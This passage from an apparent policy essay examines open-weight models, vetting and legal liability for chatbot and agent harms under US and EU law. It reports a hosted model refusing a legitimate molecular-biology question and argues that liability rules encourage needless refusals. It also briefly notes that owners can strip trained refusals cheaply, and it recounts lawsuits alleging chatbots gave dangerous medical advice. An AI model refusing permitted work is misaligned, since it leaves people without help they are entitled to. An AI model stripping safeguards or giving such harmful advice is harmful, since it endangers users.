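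Vetting also fails when attackers use someone else's identity. The activist in Anthropic's report used stolen access keys, so a check on the original customer would have found nothing wrong. States can give their researchers convincing institutions and documents. Vetting is likely to work best against people who act alone with few resources, the same people the skill barrier used to stop.

### Once a model can be downloaded

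Unlike chemicals, which get used up and have to be bought again, a downloaded model never runs out, and its owner can give away any number of copies.

Vetting and built-in safeguards both weaken once people can run their own copy of a model, because both depend on a provider that stands between the user and the model. As Toh and Jain explain, a company that hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit how fast people use it, cut them off, update the model's safeguards or withdraw it. The company can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's computer, and it can't check the identity of a person who gets the model from a friend.

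The downloaded model includes its trained refusals, but its new owner can remove them. Toh and Jain cite research in which removing them from a large open-weight model cost less than $200 in computing. A classifier is even easier to avoid, because the owner doesn't have to run it. The developer's safety tests therefore provide little evidence about the altered versions that people share.

METR's essay argues that if a trial finds a danger in a hosted model, its provider can still tighten the safeguards, so a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. A developer can't recall an open-weight model, so the trial has to come before the release. The 2025 laboratory trial would be poor support for releasing a model in 2026, because newer models no longer make many of the mistakes that older ones made.

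Strict safeguards on hosted models can also drive honest users to open ones. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a legitimate question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, but all four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist scored the best answers from two of them at 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5's at 75%. The exact scores don't mean much because there was only one question and one judge, but the result suggests that a refusal by a leading hosted model no longer keeps much ordinary biological knowledge out of reach.

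The researcher ran these models through an online service, and the whole comparison cost $4.59. Many people who use open-weight models presumably use such services too, because the largest models need expensive computers. These services could vet customers and run their own classifiers. That would restore some of the lost protection, though an attacker with enough money could still buy the computers.

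Keeping a model private or vetting its users may not be enough either if a coding agent can rebuild it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether agents can rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns that if they can, safeguards that depend on keeping the original closed may fail, and predicts that agents will get better at the task.

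This doesn't justify banning all open-weight models. Toh and Jain point out that people can run them privately, adapt them to neglected languages and study them without a company's permission. For weaker models, those benefits easily outweigh the danger, and Toh and Jain would forbid downloads only of models near the frontier. But the models near the frontier this year will soon be ordinary. Vetting the users of hosted models protects against misuse of a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too.

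## Who is answerable when there is no trained operator

A patient given the wrong tablets can sue the pharmacist, report her to the licensing board and usually collect from her insurer. Every safeguard fails sometimes, and the law has long relied on professionals to answer for the failures. Someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot at home has no professional to hold responsible. They may have a claim against the company that made the chatbot, or they may have to bear the loss.

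### The doctor as the person to warn

American drug makers have a duty to warn people about the dangers of their products. Under the learned-intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug can usually meet that duty by warning the doctor. According to *A New Intermediary* (2025), by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the rule assumes that doctors deal directly with patients, can evaluate a drug's risks and are best placed to give each patient the right warning.

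Suppose the maker of warfarin clearly warns doctors about the danger of combining it with ibuprofen, and a doctor prescribes both without telling the patient about the danger. The patient's claim is then usually against the doctor, for malpractice or for failing to get her informed consent. The rule passes the duty to warn her on to someone who knows her.

A drug manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, but not when no doctor is involved. In 1970 a nurse at a public clinic in Texas gave a baby an oral polio vaccine, and the baby developed polio. No doctor had considered whether she should have it. In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer had reason to know that clinics gave the vaccine without a doctor's assessment, so it should have warned her parents or arranged for the clinic to do so.

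*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. If software flags a drug interaction in a doctor's records system, the doctor still decides what to tell the patient, and the developer may be able to rely on the rule. A chatbot that advises the patient directly has no doctor in between, so the reason for protecting its developer disappears. Etkin and Joralemon think courts could instead apply negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, or strict product liability, which doesn't. It is still unsettled in US law which of the two applies.

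The loss of that protection doesn't automatically give the patient a claim. The chatbot's developer didn't make the ibuprofen, and the company that did has already printed a warning about blood thinners on the box. The patient would still have to show that the developer owed her a duty of its own and that the bad answer caused the bleeding.

Some of the responsibility may return to doctors. Etkin and Joralemon suggest that courts could eventually find a doctor negligent for never asking whether a patient has followed a chatbot's advice about medicines. They cite a survey of nearly 1,700 US doctors in which 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI. Asking takes little time and might catch a mistake before it does harm. But it makes the doctor partly answerable for a conversation she wasn't in, and it doesn't help people who have no doctor.

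### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies to products, but AI companies have argued in court that they provide a service. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a teenager who died by suicide sued the company whose chatbot he had been talking to. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product for her claim that its design was defective, despite the disclaimers in the company's terms of service. The parties settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review the ruling, so other judges are free to disagree.

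Even if a chatbot is a product, its answers may not be. The law firm Reed Smith explains that courts allow claims about a product's design or functions but dismiss claims about the ideas it expresses. That is why readers can't normally sue a publisher under product liability law for bad advice in a book. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman on warfarin that she can take ibuprofen, the defect could be the answer itself or, as her lawyer would argue, the design that let the chatbot answer without asking about her other medicines.

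Two principles of product liability would help her. One is that a manufacturer has to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. People stand on chairs to change light bulbs, so if a chair collapses under someone doing that, its maker can't use the defense that chairs are meant for sitting.

A warning doesn't excuse a manufacturer from making a safer design when one is reasonably available. The American Law Institute's influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) adopts this principle, and the Texas Supreme Court applied it the same year after a tyre exploded and injured a mechanic. He had put a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, despite a label on the tyre warning against it. The manufacturer still lost, because it could have used a safer design that its competitors already had. Machinery designers follow a similar principle under ISO 12100, which ranks warnings last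 among safety measures.

Small print that tells users to check important information is a warning, whereas a chatbot that asks which other medicines someone takes has a safer design. In the small test by Hua and colleagues, a short instruction made models ask more questions before giving advice. If that works as well in ordinary use, a provider may find it hard to justify relying on the small print. The injured person would still have to show that being asked about her other medicines would have prevented her injury, which is difficult when the system can give two people different answers to the same question.

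### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that the company's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them (Fortune, 2025). They also say that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If proven, this would be evidence that a safer design was available.

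In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. TechSpot reported that OpenAI also argued his own "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm. OpenAI's terms of service prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

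The argument about misuse looks weaker than the one about causation. Under California law, misuse completely defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Less surprising mistakes by the injured person can reduce the damages. OpenAI had written a rule against these conversations and trained ChatGPT to respond to them, so it is hard to see how the company could have failed to foresee them.

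The 100 referrals are better evidence for OpenAI on whether its safeguards were reasonable. But a jury could conclude that a careful company would have tried something else after the first few dozen failed. Causation is harder for the family to prove, because a suicide seldom has a single cause and the court has to decide what would have happened if ChatGPT had behaved differently.

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. The order covers how the courts will manage the cases, not whether OpenAI is liable. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) described the litigation as still unfolding. Daily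 Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a related federal case can proceed in parallel because a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it.

Newer lawsuits are closer to the case of the woman on warfarin. Tech Justice Law Project's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly misdiagnosed a man with a potentially life-threatening condition and often failed to tell him to get urgent care. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the court accepts that argument, laws that reserve medical work for professionals could apply to a general-purpose chatbot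 that never claimed to be a doctor.

### What European law requires of a person at home

The European Union's AI Act gives most of its duties to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, which use them. The Act calls both "operators", along with importers and distributors. A deployer can be an individual, but not one who uses AI for a "personal non-professional activity". The Act's text appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

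A woman who asks a chatbot about her own medication has no duties as a deployer. If she works at a clinic and asks the same question about a patient, the clinic is probably a deployer, even though the chatbot and her ability to judge its answer are the same. As a deployer, the clinic would have to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the AI literacy duty in July 2026. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Now they have to take measures to support its development, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The regulation says that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden on small businesses. Neither version required an examination,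 so even at work the duty has always been much closer to staff training than to licensing.

The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices. The provider has to build in ways for a person to understand, override and stop the system. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. This comes closest to the old idea of a trained operator with the power to refuse. But the July amendments postponed the rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

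An ordinary chatbot usually falls outside the high-risk rules, because the category depends largely on the purpose the provider intends. The table lists each party's duties.

| Duty | Person using a chatbot at home | Organisation using AI at work | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support AI literacy | None | For its staff | For its staff |
| Make human oversight possible | None | Assign competent people, for high-risk systems only | Build in the controls, for high-risk systems only |
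| Tell people they are dealing with an AI | None | Mostly the provider's duty | Yes, unless it is obvious |
| Prevent sexual images of real people without their consent | No clear duty under the Act, though criminal law may apply | Must not use AI for this purpose | Must have reasonable safeguards |

The last row is the clearest example of a legal duty to make AI foolproof. The July amendments ban providers from marketing a system without adequate safeguards if it can foreseeably produce such images or child sexual abuse material. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the ban applies from 2 December 2026. The safeguards must take account of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. The regulation's examples of safeguards include trained refusals, filters and abuse detection. Providers must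 also respond when people report getting round the safeguards.

Legislators could write that rule because they could specify the images they wanted to prevent. A rule against bad medical advice would be much harder to write.

### Compensation under the revised European rules

People injured by an AI system might be able to claim compensation under Europe's revised Product Liability Directive. Fines under the AI Act don't compensate them. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, so an AI developer can be liable as a manufacturer without proof that it was careless. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss of data that people don't use for work, so someone whose agent deletes their family photographs might have a claim.

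Courts applying the directive must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, including some kinds of misuse. According to its introduction, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to injured people, so terms of service like OpenAI's would have less effect in a European claim. A court can still reduce the damages if the injured person was partly at fault.

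A patient with only a record of her conversation would struggle to prove that a model was defective. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The American steamboat law of 1838 had a similar presumption for boiler explosions, but it achieved little because few victims sued. Many people who lose a few hundred euros to an agent's mistake won't sue either.

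The directive only partly addresses bad advice because it doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours. It should have said minutes, and a reader had a painful reaction. The court held, under the older directive, that the mistake did not make the newspaper a defective product. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot is software that tailors its answer to the person asking, and I suspect this will matter to judges.

 

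How well these rules work will also depend on each country's version of them, as *Beyond Automation* points out.

### A register of AI agents

A further problem with agents is that a shop or bank may not know whose instructions they are following. In June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a draft law on agents that shop, post or manage accounts for people on large online platforms. The draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would require providers of these agents to register first with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove providers that broke the rules.

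The draft would require an agent to act with the care of "an ordinarily prudent person", follow the user's directions, avoid reasonably foreseeable harm to the user and keep records of its actions. Providers couldn't use their terms of service to escape these duties. The agent would have some of the obligations of a human professional, and the provider's registration would take the place of a licence.

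CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reported that providers would have to link each agent to the identity of the person behind it. The draft bill requires a way to verify that a request comes from an agent acting for a user, and calls for technical standards to verify the agent's identity and registration. It does not expressly require attaching a person's name to every agent.

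The American rule also treats people who run an agent for themselves as providers. A hobbyist who used a downloaded model to shop on a large platform would have to register, although the FTC could let people do so by vouching for themselves. European law takes nearly the opposite approach by exempting personal use. The American rule would make agents easier to trace, but registration is a large burden for someone who only wants to do their own shopping.

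Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. If someone asks for "a good hotel in New York" and the agent books one that is far more expensive than they expected, the user, the hotel, the booking site or the agent's provider could bear the loss. The draft leaves some of this to a working group, which would propose ways to protect businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or genuine mistakes.

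### Who can foresee, prevent and pay

A sensible way to divide responsibility is to ask who could have foreseen the harm, who could have prevented it most cheaply and who can afford to pay for it. The answers vary with the kind of harm.

| Harm | Who can foresee it | Who can prevent it | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical answer at home | The provider, from many similar conversations; the user, if she knows which facts matter | The provider, by asking questions; the user, by checking | Usually the provider |
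| Agent makes an unwanted purchase | Both | The provider, with spending limits; the user, with clear instructions | The provider, or sometimes the bank |
| User deliberately harms someone | The user; the provider, if there are warning signs | The user; the provider, in some cases | Often only the provider |
| Accident with a downloaded model | The user; the developer, before release | The user; the developer, before release | Possibly nobody |

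An example with invented numbers shows why the first row favours making the provider responsible. Suppose ten million people a year ask a chatbot about painkillers, and 100 of them suffer serious bleeding because it overlooked another medicine they were taking. At $200,000 a case, the total cost is $20 million. If the chatbot asked users about their other medicines and this prevented half of the cases, it would save $10 million and might cost the provider $1 million. A five-hour course for every user would take 50 million hours. Even if it prevented every case, it would save only 40 cents per hour of study.

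The provider can also spread the cost of the remaining 50 cases, at $1 per user. If users bear their own losses, 50 people lose $200,000 each, and some of them would be unable to pay.

Users could become careless if the provider has to pay for all harm. This worry is easy to exaggerate when the user is the one who would be hurt, but it is more serious when an agent might harm somebody else. Under shared responsibility, a user who ignored a clear and specific warning receives less compensation. Clicking through a permission prompt should not be enough to reduce it, since even professional testers rarely caught dangerous commands.

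The better objection to provider liability is that it encourages refusals. A provider that has to pay for harmful answers but not for harmful refusals will tell more people to see a doctor, including some who can't see one. Courts could reduce this effect by asking whether the provider took reasonable care with the whole conversation, instead of treating every wrong answer as a defect. Patients would be less certain of compensation, but they would probably get a more useful chatbot.

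A user who deliberately misuses a system has chosen the harm and should answer for it first. The provider's share of responsibility should depend on what it knew. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone may have to take reasonable steps to protect that person. Lawfare has discussed how this principle might apply to AI companies, which may have similar signs that a user is dangerous or in danger. A broad duty would push companies to read more private conversations and report more innocent people, so any duty would have to be limited to serious and specific threats.

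The developer of a downloaded model can't see or stop users' conversations, which is a good reason to hold the developer responsible mainly for what it could have foreseen and prevented before release. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That protects volunteers, but it may leave an injured person with a claim only against a user who has no money. Most countries dealt with the same problem on the roads by making drivers buy insurance. A similar rule might work for people who run powerful agents that can harm others, provided that somebody can find out who those people are.
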